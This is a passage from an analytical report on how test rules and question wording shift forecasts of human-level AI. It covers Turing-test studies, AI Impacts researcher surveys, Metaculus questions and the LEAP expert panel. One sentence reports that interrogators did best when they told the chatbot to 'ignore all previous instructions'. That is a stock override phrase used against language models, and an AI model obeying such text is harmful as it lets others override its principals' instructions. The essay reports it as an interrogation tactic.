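Language models first did well in an easier version of the test. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), each participant talked to a single partner for five minutes. Participants took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and ELIZA 22% of the time, but they recognised real people as human more often than either. GPT-4 therefore passed if the threshold was 50%, but not if it had to be as convincing as a real person. This format is close to Turing's 1952 version, and the researchers first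 circulated the result in 2024. If five minutes is long enough, Turing's forecast for that version was at least 28 years too pessimistic.

In March 2025, Jones and Bergen reported success in the three-player game in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, and after at most five minutes had to choose which was human. The judges, who all took turns as the human contestant too, were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants.

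Some of the language models received only minimal instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with some background, such as recent news. Others were also given a *persona* to adopt, that of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report the percentage of games in which the interrogator judged the machine to be the human.

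| System | Prolific participants | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 76% | 69% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 65% | 45% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal instructions | 47% | 26% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 42% | 28% |
| ELIZA | 27% | 18% |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 25% | 17% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with its persona significantly more often than the real person. Jones and Bergen suggest that it matched people's expectations of a human better than actual humans did, and that the human contestants might have done as well if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

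Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators are not significantly better than chance at identifying the human. Both models met this standard in both groups when given personas. With minimal instructions, both met it among Prolific participants but not among undergraduates. The standard is easier to meet in a small study, because only a large difference from 50% is statistically significant. Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 without a persona to be the human in 32 of 76 games (42%), which counts as a pass, but the same percentage in 500 games would have been a clear failure.

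Turing's figure of 30% is much easier to reach. Without a persona, both models exceeded it among Prolific participants but not among undergraduates. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, came within three percentage points of it with the Prolific group, so a machine evidently needs very little ability to get most of the way there. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, so it benefited from being unlike modern chatbots.

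Few interrogators asked the kinds of questions Turing had imagined. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they typed something strange or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions. However, these tactics were rare, and the people who used them may have been better interrogators anyway.

### Longer games and different judges

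A common objection was that five minutes is too short, especially when an interrogator divides them between two conversations. Jones and Bergen therefore ran another 396 games on Prolific in which everyone had to talk for the full 15 minutes. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they used GPT-5. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

LLaMa provides the best comparison because the researchers tested the same model with the same persona at both lengths and drew the judges from the same website. Its result fell from 65% to 56%, but the standard error of that difference is about six percentage points, so the fall could be due to chance. Even if the extra time did help the judges, the model still passed.

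Temtsin and colleagues reached the opposite result in a laboratory in New Zealand, where interrogators could take as long as they liked. The interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo correctly in 36 of 37 games, taking about 14 minutes on average. In a separate set of 37 games, in which a man imitated a woman as Turing had described, interrogators were right only 16 times. To pass, the machine had to be about as hard to identify as the man, and it failed by a wide margin.

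This doesn't show that unlimited time makes language models fail. Verdicts in the study were no more accurate in longer games. GPT-4-Turbo was also older than the models Jones and Bergen tested, and it was told to write formally in at most two sentences, whereas their persona used slang. Temtsin and colleagues thought their result might extend to other language models and that the technology might need several more generations before another such test was worthwhile. Later results make both suggestions doubtful.

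In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026). They had predicted that Finnish judges would detect it, because Finnish makes up a small part of the text such models learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. The games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of the 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 mistook the machine for the human, and 3 were too uncertain to count either way.

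The model passed by the researchers' standard, but the sample was small. Of the 33 judges who reached a verdict, 52% were right, with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The judges' true accuracy could be almost 70%, so the result doesn't show whether nobody can detect the machine or it only just fulfils Turing's forecast.

The games were also less thorough than their length suggests. Each participant judged one conversation while competing in another, and judges asked only five questions on average. In Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, a typical conversation contained 22 messages, about half from the interrogator. A rule that sets the number of minutes therefore does not fix how much questioning the machine faces.

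No one has yet published a large three-party test with expert judges, and Jones and Bergen leave that to future work. In their studies, people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no better at spotting them. But these were ordinary participants with somewhat different habits, not specialists who had practised. The Finnish judges were wrong more often than right when they relied on style, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They did better when they looked for known weaknesses of language models, which suggests training might help.

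Expertise in the subject of conversation may help too. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the facts and the slang right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

### Which rule moves the date most?

The table shows when a machine first passed each version of the test, with a blank where none has. Each date is when the test was run or its result published, so a machine able to pass may have existed earlier.

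| Version | Questioning | Judges | Requirement | Date passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's 1950 forecast, ignoring storage | 5 minutes | Average interrogators | Judges right at most 70% of the time | 2014 if Goostman counts, otherwise 2025 |
| Turing's 1952 version | Not stated | Non-experts | Fools a considerable proportion | 2024 if 5 minutes is enough |
| Loebner silver medal | 5–25 minutes | Varied | Fools half the judges | |
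| San Diego three-party test, with persona | 5 minutes | Students and paid participants | Judges no better than chance | March 2025 |
| The same, minimal instructions | 5 minutes | Students and paid participants | Judges no better than chance in both groups | |
| The same, with persona | 15 minutes | Paid participants | Judges no better than chance | By May 2026 |
| New Zealand test | No limit | Non-experts | As hard to identify as a man imitating a woman | |
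| Finnish test | No limit | Volunteers | Judges no better than chance | May 2026 |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | 2 hours per candidate | Three chosen by a committee | Fools two judges and ranks high enough | |

The choice of pass mark has changed the date most so far. A mark of 30% gives 2014, if the Goostman event is accepted, while a mark of 50% gives 2025 for the three-party game. The gap is this long because chatbots improved slowly for most of the period. ELIZA fooled 23% of Jones and Bergen's interrogators, and Goostman, some 35 years newer, fooled 33% of its judges. The formats differed, so the comparison is loose, but at that pace raising the pass mark by a few percentage points would delay the date by decades. Language models then improved so quickly that they may have gone from 30% to 50% in only a year or two.

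In the controlled experiments, the persona made the largest difference, adding 18 to 41 percentage points to a model's result, depending on the model and the judges. Changing the judges from undergraduates to Prolific participants added 6 to 21 points. A forecaster in early 2025 would therefore have had to ask whether the rules allowed a persona before saying whether machines had passed. The effect on the date may be modest, though. In the Finnish test, ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own role instructions from the description of the experiment that the human players received, so by May 2026 a model could apparently write the instructions that had needed a researcher a year earlier.

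The length of the test has mattered less than critics expected, at least up to 15 minutes. LLaMa-3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, passed at both 5 and 15 minutes with the same persona, so tripling the time did not change the date for that model. A two-hour test might, since a person would have time to return to an earlier answer, change the subject repeatedly and check whether the contestant remembers.

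There is less evidence about judge expertise than about any of the bet's other rules, and it could delay the date more than any of them. The computer fails a trial if two of the three judges detect it, so the result depends heavily on whether the committee picks members of the public or people who have spent years studying language models. The bet still has no announced winner. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, Barnett (2020) asks in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* whether a computer will pass in time. Forecasters there have put the chance at 85%, without knowing who the judges will be.

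## Surveys of AI researchers: similar events, different definitions

The versions of the Turing test differ in several rules at once, and different people have forecast them in different years. Measuring how far a definition alone moves the date requires asking comparable people about two definitions at the same time. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has done this in four surveys of AI researchers since 2016. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of two events in which machines outperform people at all work, and estimated when it would happen. The two events sound almost identical, but in the 2023 survey the forecast date for one was 69 years later than for the other.

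### Every task and every occupation

The first event is *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

The second is *full automation of labour*, or FAOL. The survey counts an occupation as fully automatable once unaided machines can do the work better and more cheaply than people. FAOL arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". When the survey restates this definition, it calls an occupation a "task" that machines could be built to do.

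Both definitions exclude work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Both also contain the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a robot surgeon counts even if no hospital uses it.

An occupation seems to be either one large, complicated task or a collection of smaller ones. If so, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and consistent forecasters would date FAOL no later than HLMI.

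AI Impacts sends the survey to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences and journals. In 2023, about 15% of those contacted took part, with 1,714 respondents giving dates for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people, so many of the others probably worked out their answers as they filled in the form. Such answers may be more sensitive to the question's wording than settled opinions would be.

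### From three answers to one date

Nobody in these surveys gives only a single year. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. Grace and colleagues turn these into a combined forecast in three steps:

1. They fit a smooth curve, from a family called the gamma distribution, to each person's three pairs. The curve gives that person's probability for every year.
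2. They average the curves. If three people give HLMI an 80%, 50% and 5% chance of arriving by 2045, the combined chance for 2045 is 45%.
3. They report the year in which the average reaches 50%.

This combined 50% year is not the median of the respondents' own 50% years. In the example, it falls after 2045, although the middle respondent's own 50% year is exactly 2045. The 2016 survey shows that the difference can matter. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives a median answer of 100 years for a 50% chance of FAOL, which would be 2116, while the combined forecast from the same survey was 2136. (The median may include only the respondents who named years for set probabilities, so the method of combining answers may not explain the whole difference.)

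A gamma curve also approaches 100% eventually, so the combined forecast cannot include "never". A respondent who thinks machines will never do every job can only give very low probabilities or very distant years, which the curve converts into a date. In the RAND study, the upper quartile for the original question could be "never", whereas the same opinions would produce a late year in the AI Impacts surveys.

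For distant events, the date also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Half of the respondents state probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, but the combined date for FAOL in 2023 was 93 years ahead. Suppose two people give FAOL a 20% chance within 50 years. One gives it 4% within 10 years and 9% within 20, and the other gives it 1% and 4%. Neither gives a probability for any later date, but the fitted curves reach 50% after roughly 155 years for the first person and 100 years for the second. The second person's date is about half a century earlier, even though they thought FAOL less likely in the near future, because a curve that starts lower has to rise faster to reach the same 20%.

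### The gap in four rounds

Grace and colleagues give the combined dates for the first three surveys. AI Impacts conducted the fourth in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report from the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, gives its combined dates.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years | Years until FAOL ÷ years until HLMI |
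|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

The gap is much too large to have arisen by chance from who received which question. Even if the 774 answers about FAOL had a standard deviation of 200 years, their median would have a standard error of only about nine years. The order of the dates was also the same in all four surveys.

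The gap in years has almost halved since 2022, but both events are also forecast to be closer, and the gap has grown slightly relative to their distance. In 2016, FAOL was 2.7 times as far away as HLMI, and by the end of 2024 it was about four times as far. The ratio was similar for the 10% dates in the 2023 forecasts, where HLMI reached a 10% chance in 2027, four years ahead, and FAOL in 2037, fourteen years ahead. The FAOL group's forecasts therefore look roughly like the HLMI group's stretched over about four times as many years.

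Researchers also shortened both forecasts by similar proportions after ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The time remaining until HLMI fell by 37%, from 38 years to 24, and the time remaining until FAOL fell by 35%, from 142 years to 93. The date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for FAOL 48 years earlier, so the number of years alone could suggest that ChatGPT changed researchers' minds far more about jobs than about tasks.

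The two dates don't always move together, however. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the date for FAOL moved 28 years later. The 2016 and 2022 surveys were much smaller, so a few very late answers may have had more effect on their FAOL dates.

Press reports and academic papers have mostly quoted the earlier date. AI Impacts contributed to this by giving only the HLMI date (2059) in its first summary of the 2022 results, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, though it conceded there that leaving out the FAOL answers biased the figure. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 survey for AI Impacts, instead combined the two questions and obtained 2073. That is a reasonable summary if both groups were dating the same event and the wording only pushed their answers in opposite directions, but if they were dating different events, 2073 isn't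 a forecast of either.

### Could an expected disaster explain the gap?

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point out two differences between the questions besides the definitions. First, only the HLMI group was told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL group could allow for wars, pandemics or a ban on AI research, any of which would make the date later.

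The published figures allow a rough check of this explanation. In the 2023 forecasts, HLMI had a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between these points puts its chance by 2037 at about 30%. FAOL had a 10% chance by 2037. If the two events are the same and only the assumption differs, then

10% = 30% × (1 − q)

where q is the chance that a disruption prevents the event from happening by 2037. This makes q about 67%. The average respondent would have to think it twice as likely as not that a catastrophe or a political decision would stop AI progress within fourteen years. If the HLMI chance by 2037 was only 20%, q would still be 50%. Some researchers may hold such views, but it is hard to believe that they are typical, especially as the FAOL question never mentioned disruption. The assumption might explain a few years of the gap.

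### The occupations that came first

The other difference is what respondents had to think about before answering. The FAOL group first estimated when four occupations would be automated: truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. They then had to think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable, and give a date for it. They gave a date for all occupations only after this.

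Someone who has just named psychotherapist as the hardest job to automate and given it 80 years can hardly say that machines will be able to do every job in 30. The HLMI group was not asked to name the hardest task, and the survey's examples of tasks came from a list of 39 that included folding laundry, transcribing speech and writing a high-school history essay. In 2023, respondents gave all but six of the 39 at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. People with examples like these in mind may have taken "every task" to mean "every task like these".

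This may be a case of unpacking, in which naming parts of an event changes how people judge it. But even if naming occupations caused the gap, the FAOL date isn't necessarily the distorted one. FAOL requires machines to be capable of every occupation, so its date depends on the hardest one, and asking people to identify that occupation may help them answer the question properly. The HLMI group might also have given later dates if someone had asked them which task would be last.

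The question about the last job cannot be the only cause of the gap, because the gap already appears in answers to earlier questions about single occupations. In the 2023 results, the dates for surgeon and AI researcher were both later than the date for HLMI. One group of researchers thus expected machines to do every task before another group expected them to do either of these jobs.

AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so a further test is possible. Each respondent considered four of the 39 tasks. If AI Impacts drew the four independently at random, about half of the respondents would have received at least one of the six distant ones. If examples affect how people understand "every task", those respondents should have given later dates for HLMI than the others. This comparison would show whether examples matter within the HLMI group, but not how much of the 69 years they explain.

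### What respondents may mean by a task

The remaining explanations concern the wording of the questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the preprint of the 2023 results, suggested that some respondents may have included physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. Their dates for occupations would then have depended on capable robots as well as clever software. The preprint also suggested that respondents might have dated the actual adoption of machines when asked about labour, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

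Physical work can't be the whole explanation, because respondents also gave a later date than HLMI for the job of AI researcher, which is done mostly at a computer. They may have thought their own profession unusually difficult, or known more about its details than about those of a salesperson's job.

A different reading of "task" fits the date for AI researchers better. In everyday use, a task is limited and well specified, such as translating a page or testing a program. An occupation also includes deciding what needs doing, dealing with vague or conflicting demands, and taking responsibility for the result over months or years. Someone who reads the words this way can consistently expect machines to do every task in 2047 and every occupation much later. On this reading, HLMI no longer entails FAOL, and the two groups haven't contradicted each other because they answered questions about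 different events.

The surveys do not show how many respondents read the question this way, because AI Impacts did not ask what they had taken "task" to include. Differences between the two groups cannot explain the gap, because AI Impacts assigned respondents at random, and neither can the answer format, because both formats were used for each event. Given the calculation above, the assumption about disruption is unlikely to be the main cause. But the word "occupation" and the sequence of specific occupations always appeared together, so these data cannot show how much each contributed.

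An experiment could separate these explanations. Half the respondents would date "every task" and the other half "every occupation". Within each half, some would receive the assumption about disruption and some would not, and some would first have to name the hardest case. This makes eight groups, each with about 311 people if the sample were the 2,488 who dated HLMI or FAOL in 2023. After respondents gave one date, the organisers could also ask them for the other. If most people then dated FAOL decades after HLMI, with both definitions in front of them, they must think of the two as different events. If they moved the dates closer together, the gap would look more like an effect of presentation.

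Researchers' dates for all tasks don't seem to come from combining their views on particular tasks. Between 2016 and 2023 the date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, yet of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 received later dates in the newer surveys and 3 received earlier ones. The dates for truck driver, salesperson and surgeon also moved later, while the date for FAOL moved 20 years earlier. A forecast for all tasks should move later, or at least not much earlier, when the dates for most known tasks do, unless the hardest tasks have become easier. However, respondents can't be expected to derive one answer from the other in a short questionnaire.

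Grace and colleagues obtained a third estimate of human-level performance without using either definition. They asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI, and what fraction of the remaining distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. An area that covered a third of the distance in ten years would need another twenty at the same rate. The median of these projections was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But each projection covers only one area, such as computer vision, and machines could reach human level in most areas long before they reach it in all of them. The median therefore doesn't show that the HLMI date is the better estimate for all areas.

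### Naming a year or naming a probability

AI Impacts also varied how people answered. In the *fixed-probabilities* format, respondents gave the number of years until the event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. In the *fixed-years* format, they gave the probability that it would happen within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one format for the whole survey.

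In 2023, respondents who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040. Those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away, in 2057. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Both groups saw the same definition of HLMI, so a change in presentation alone can double the forecast time until an event. Part of the gap between HLMI and FAOL may well have a similar cause.

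The difference may arise partly because the fixed-probabilities format asks when the event will have a 90% chance, which suggests that it will eventually become that likely. In the fixed-years format, a sceptic can give 15% for the longest period, and the fitted curve then puts the 50% year far beyond any year the sceptic considered. Respondents may also find it harder to imagine the world in exactly 20 years than to think of a year in which machines might do everything. The surveys show the size of the effect but don't test these explanations.

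Nobody knows which format is more accurate, because HLMI has not happened yet. Respondents also dated individual tasks in both formats, and machines have since managed some of them, which allows a partial test, but the results would be hard to interpret. The survey counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to, so the first public success may come later than the date the task became feasible. And if AI progresses quickly in the years after a survey, the format that produces earlier dates will look better, whether or not it helps people think more clearly. A fair comparison would also need periods of slow progress, or forecasts of many unrelated technologies.

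AI Impacts sensibly averages the two formats, but the resulting date of 2047 still depends on having roughly equal numbers of people in each. An otherwise identical survey that used only one format would have reported 2040 or 2057, and readers would not have known that the other format would give a different date.

A much larger effect appeared when the Forecasting Research Institute asked college-educated members of the public about the risk of human extinction from AI. Ezra Karger and colleagues describe the study in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). Some participants estimated the risk as a percentage. Others gave odds, such as 1 in 1,000, after seeing the odds of some rare events as examples. Grace and colleagues report that the answers differed by a factor of almost a million, which is like the difference between 5% and about 1 in 20 million.

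People who answer in percentages tend to use whole numbers, so the lowest answer they usually give above zero is 1%. Someone who thinks extinction is a remote possibility may write 1% to mean only "unlikely". Odds make it easier to express much smaller chances, and people can see from the examples how small those chances can be. But the examples may also have led people to class extinction with freak accidents. Because the format and the examples changed together, the result does not show which had more effect.

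AI researchers probably have more practice with probabilities than the public does, and Grace and colleagues think this may protect them somewhat. They also found that the respondents who had thought most about the risks of AI gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. Small percentages still matter to the timing questions. In the example of the two respondents who gave FAOL a 20% chance within 50 years, the difference between 4% and 1% for the first decade helped move the date by half a century. A respondent who wrote 4% only because it looked like a small number would have greatly changed their own 50% year.

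Some changes of wording have smaller effects. In 2023, AI Impacts asked about extinction in three slightly different ways, all in percentages, and the median answers were 5% or 10%. In another question, it gave some respondents four examples of "AI safety research" and others five, and the extra example made no difference. The amount of rewording is a poor guide to the size of its effect, so the effect has to be measured for each question.

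### Earlier surveys with other definitions

In 1972, long before AI Impacts began, the British machine intelligence pioneer Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. He reported the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). Nearly all expected it to take at least twenty years, and they divided roughly between twenty, fifty and more than fifty years.

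The phrase "adult human level" doesn't specify a test, so the respondents had to decide what it required. The last category also grouped someone who expected success in 2030 with someone who thought it impossible. Michie's poll shows that few specialists of the time expected rapid success, but not whether the rest disagreed about computers or about what counts as an adult's intelligence.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about a more definite event in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a survey they conducted in 2012 and 2013. They too called it high-level machine intelligence, but defined it as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. AI Impacts' version requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine could meet Müller and Bostrom's definition while failing at a third of all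 professions.

The median 50% year among Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents was 2040, while AI Impacts' combined date in 2016 was 2061. The stricter definition may explain part of the 21-year gap, since a higher requirement should take longer to meet. The surveys also differed in who answered, when, in what format, and how the organisers combined the answers.

The question format may account for more than half of the difference. Müller and Bostrom asked all respondents to name years for set probabilities, the format that gives earlier dates. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, that format alone gave 17 years, compared with 24 for both formats combined. If the ratio was the same in 2016, the 45 years to HLMI would have been about 32 in Müller and Bostrom's format, which gives 2048. Other factors would then account for the remaining eight years or so.

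The choice of respondents could easily account for a difference of eight years. Müller and Bostrom asked four groups the same question. The median was 2040 among participants at a conference on artificial general intelligence, who mostly want to build such machines, and 2050 among the most cited authors in AI. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers who took their first degree in Asia have expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America. However, adding new groups doesn't always change the result. In 2023, AI Impacts expanded its survey from two conferences to six conferences and journals, and respondents from the original two held very similar opinions to the whole sample.

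So the two definitions of HLMI may have produced almost the same date, once the format and the respondents are taken into account, even though their thresholds are very different. This may mean that researchers expect machines to progress quickly from most professions to every task. Or researchers may have had a general idea of human-level AI in mind and paid little attention to the details of either definition. The second possibility would also explain why a word such as "occupation", which brings a different picture to mind, could move the date by decades when a much higher threshold apparently moved it very little.

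One early survey asked the same people about several events, so its answers can be compared without differences in sample or year. For *How long until human-level AI?* (2011), Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel asked 21 attendees of a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence when AI would pass a Turing test, master the primary-school curriculum, do scientific work worthy of a Nobel Prize, and exceed human abilities. The median year by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of passing the Turing test was 2040.

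The participants largely agreed that superhuman AI would not arrive before the other three, but they disagreed about the order of those three. Some thought an AI would have to understand the world as a child does before it could do science. One could equally expect science to be easier for a machine than a convincing conversation, because science is more formal.

When researchers disagree about which event will come first, an average can hide the effect of a definition. Suppose half of a group gives 2030 for the Turing test and 2050 for Nobel-quality work, and the other half gives the reverse. The average date is 2040 for both events, even though every member puts them twenty years apart. AI Impacts gave each respondent only one of its two definitions, so its surveys show how far the definition moves the combined date, but not how far apart any one researcher would put the two events it defined.

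## Forecasting platforms, expert panels and timeline models

The AI Impacts surveys gave respondents a definition of a sentence or two and left them to fill in the rest themselves. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, the resolution criteria may fill a page, because the site's administrators will have to decide when the question is settled. Detailed criteria leave less room for different readings, but they also add conditions that have little to do with intelligence, and one of these can determine the date.

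### General AI on Metaculus

On one day in June 2026, Metaculus medians for three definitions of machine ability ranged from ten weeks to nearly seven years away. Forecasters gave 30 August 2026 for the first AI model to exceed an IQ of 130 on a test outside its training data, June 2028 for the first "weakly general AI system", and February 2033 for the first "general AI system". The comparison is rough because only 12 people had forecast the IQ question, against 1,700 and 1,900 for the other two, but all the forecasts came from the same site at the same time.

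The easier of the two general AI questions is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), and the harder is *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020). Each has four requirements, all of which a single system must meet.

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the standard needed for the Loebner silver medal | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio |
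| Written tests | Deciding what pronouns refer to in tricky sentences; school mathematics from the SAT, a US university entrance exam | Questions on many academic subjects; programming problems |
| Action | Exploring the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen image | Assembling a complicated model car from instructions |

According to the copy of the rules on the Longterm Wiki, the judges must "ask interesting and difficult questions" during the two-hour conversation and try to expose the machine. A machine needs to succeed only once, provided that the Metaculus administrators consider the test well designed.

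Current language models can almost certainly pass the written tests in both questions. However, to meet the SAT requirement, a system must have fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. Companies train their models on huge amounts of text and rarely disclose all of it, so a model could get full marks and still not qualify. Specialised programs mastered *Montezuma's Revenge* years ago, but they could not hold a conversation, and the rules limit how long the system may practise the game.

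*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls the conversation the hardest requirement for weakly general AI because it is the only one with an opponent. A judge can look for weaknesses, for instance by asking for something that commercial chatbots refuse to write. Language models have since passed tests of 5 and 15 minutes with ordinary judges. It is still unclear whether the administrators would accept such a test as equivalent to the silver medal, and whether a machine that needs a well-chosen persona passes "reliably". The conversation is therefore probably still the main obstacle to resolving the easier question, followed closely by the rule about SAT exams.

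For the harder question, the model car is a more likely obstacle than the conversation, because robots with the necessary dexterity may arrive years after machines that can talk and write programs. Metaculus forecasters have put the chance that a computer will win Kurzweil's bet, which also involves two-hour conversations, at 85% by the end of 2029. If they are right, the conversation probably doesn't explain a median in the 2030s for general AI, although the version in this question also allows images and audio.

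The medians have moved a good deal since 2025.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5.7 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4.7 |
| Late July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4.2 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3.2 |

In July 2025 Metaculus showed May 2027 for weakly general AI, 22 months ahead. A year later the date was 25 months ahead, so it had moved back 15 months while language models improved considerably. Some forecasters may have concluded that nobody would stage the tests. Both questions are about when a system is "devised, tested, and publicly announced", and the Loebner contest has not run since 2019, so a machine could have all the required abilities for years before anyone demonstrates them.

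Between July and October 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved nearly a year earlier, and the date for general AI moved about two years earlier. The general AI date had previously moved later, from April 2030 in February 2025 to June 2033 in October 2025. Anyone who compared only the February 2025 and October 2026 forecasts for general AI would see a seven-month delay and miss both larger movements.

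In October 2026, the lower quartile for weakly general AI on Metaculus was 23 September 2026, so a quarter of the probability lay on dates that had already passed, although the question was still open. Some forecasters had presumably not updated their answers. Others may have thought that an existing system qualified and that only the official decision was missing, in which case they were forecasting only the date of that decision.

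Forecasters on the site also gave a median of 28 months between "a (weak) AGI" and the first superintelligent AI. Counting from September 2027, this gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the first general AI system. Adding medians gives only an approximate date, and only 357 people had answered the question about the interval. The order still makes sense if forecasters think of superintelligence as software and take into account that the general AI system must be able to assemble a model car.

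The choice of statistic also affects the date. The prediction site Manifold has a copy of the harder question, also called *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which has shown an expected year of 2036. An expected year is an average, and a few very late possibilities pull it beyond the median. In October 2026 the Metaculus quartile range ran from March 2028 to October 2036, with the median much closer to the early end, so an average in the mid-2030s would not necessarily mean that Manifold's forecasters disagree with those on Metaculus.

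### The LEAP panel and its scenarios for 2030

For questions that no exam or contest could settle, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the extinction study with percentages and odds, uses a panel of people as the judge. Its *Introducing LEAP* presented the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in November 2025. The panel's members include AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

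In the first round, the panel considered three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow progress" scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher with occasional human guidance. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The institute asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as "best matching" the progress that had occurred, rather than how likely each scenario was. Its announcement then gave the average answers as probabilities, including 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one.

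Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected to both the question and the summary. If AI stopped improving altogether in 2025, the slow scenario would still be the best match, because there was nothing slower to choose. The 28% therefore included futures in which much of the slow scenario never happened. Bouchard also worried that respondents would take the least ambitious description as a minimum and adjust their expectations upwards. Forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032. (That date also fits the suspicion that robotics holds back the site's general AI question.)

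One of the report's authors, replying in a personal capacity, agreed that the summary needed the words "best matching" but defended the scenarios. He said the panel could understand that "slow" included anything slower, and that more scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey. He added that the institute had not designed the question to capture extreme outcomes, that some people even thought the slow scenario had already arrived, and that LEAP was testing the effects of framing. Bouchard replied, correctly, that one version of a question can't show how much its wording matters. Nobody knows how a fourth scenario, in which AI stagnated, would have changed the answers.

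A second objection concerned the difference between a share of the panel and a probability. Suppose Ana is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Ben thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will call it rapid and a 77% chance that nobody will. His expected share is also 23%, so both can give the same answer, even though Ana thinks a majority for "rapid" is impossible.

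Ben's best answer also depends on how the institute scores him. If it penalises the square of his error, he should answer 23%. If it penalises him in proportion to the size of his error, he should answer 0%, because that has a 77% chance of being exactly right. Few respondents probably worked this out during the survey, and one later admitted that he had answered a different question from the one on the form.

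The reply initially defended calling the results probabilities. Asking people to predict the panel's verdict gives the institute an outcome to score them against, which asking only for their opinions of progress would not. But by 2 December the institute had changed the report and the announcement to say that the average expert thought 23% of LEAP panellists would choose the rapid scenario. The correction made the summary match the question, but it did not show which question each respondent had answered.

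### A majority vote on AGI

The panel's later question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) avoids this confusion. In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, respondents gave the probability that more than half of LEAP panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this agreement, assuming it happened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

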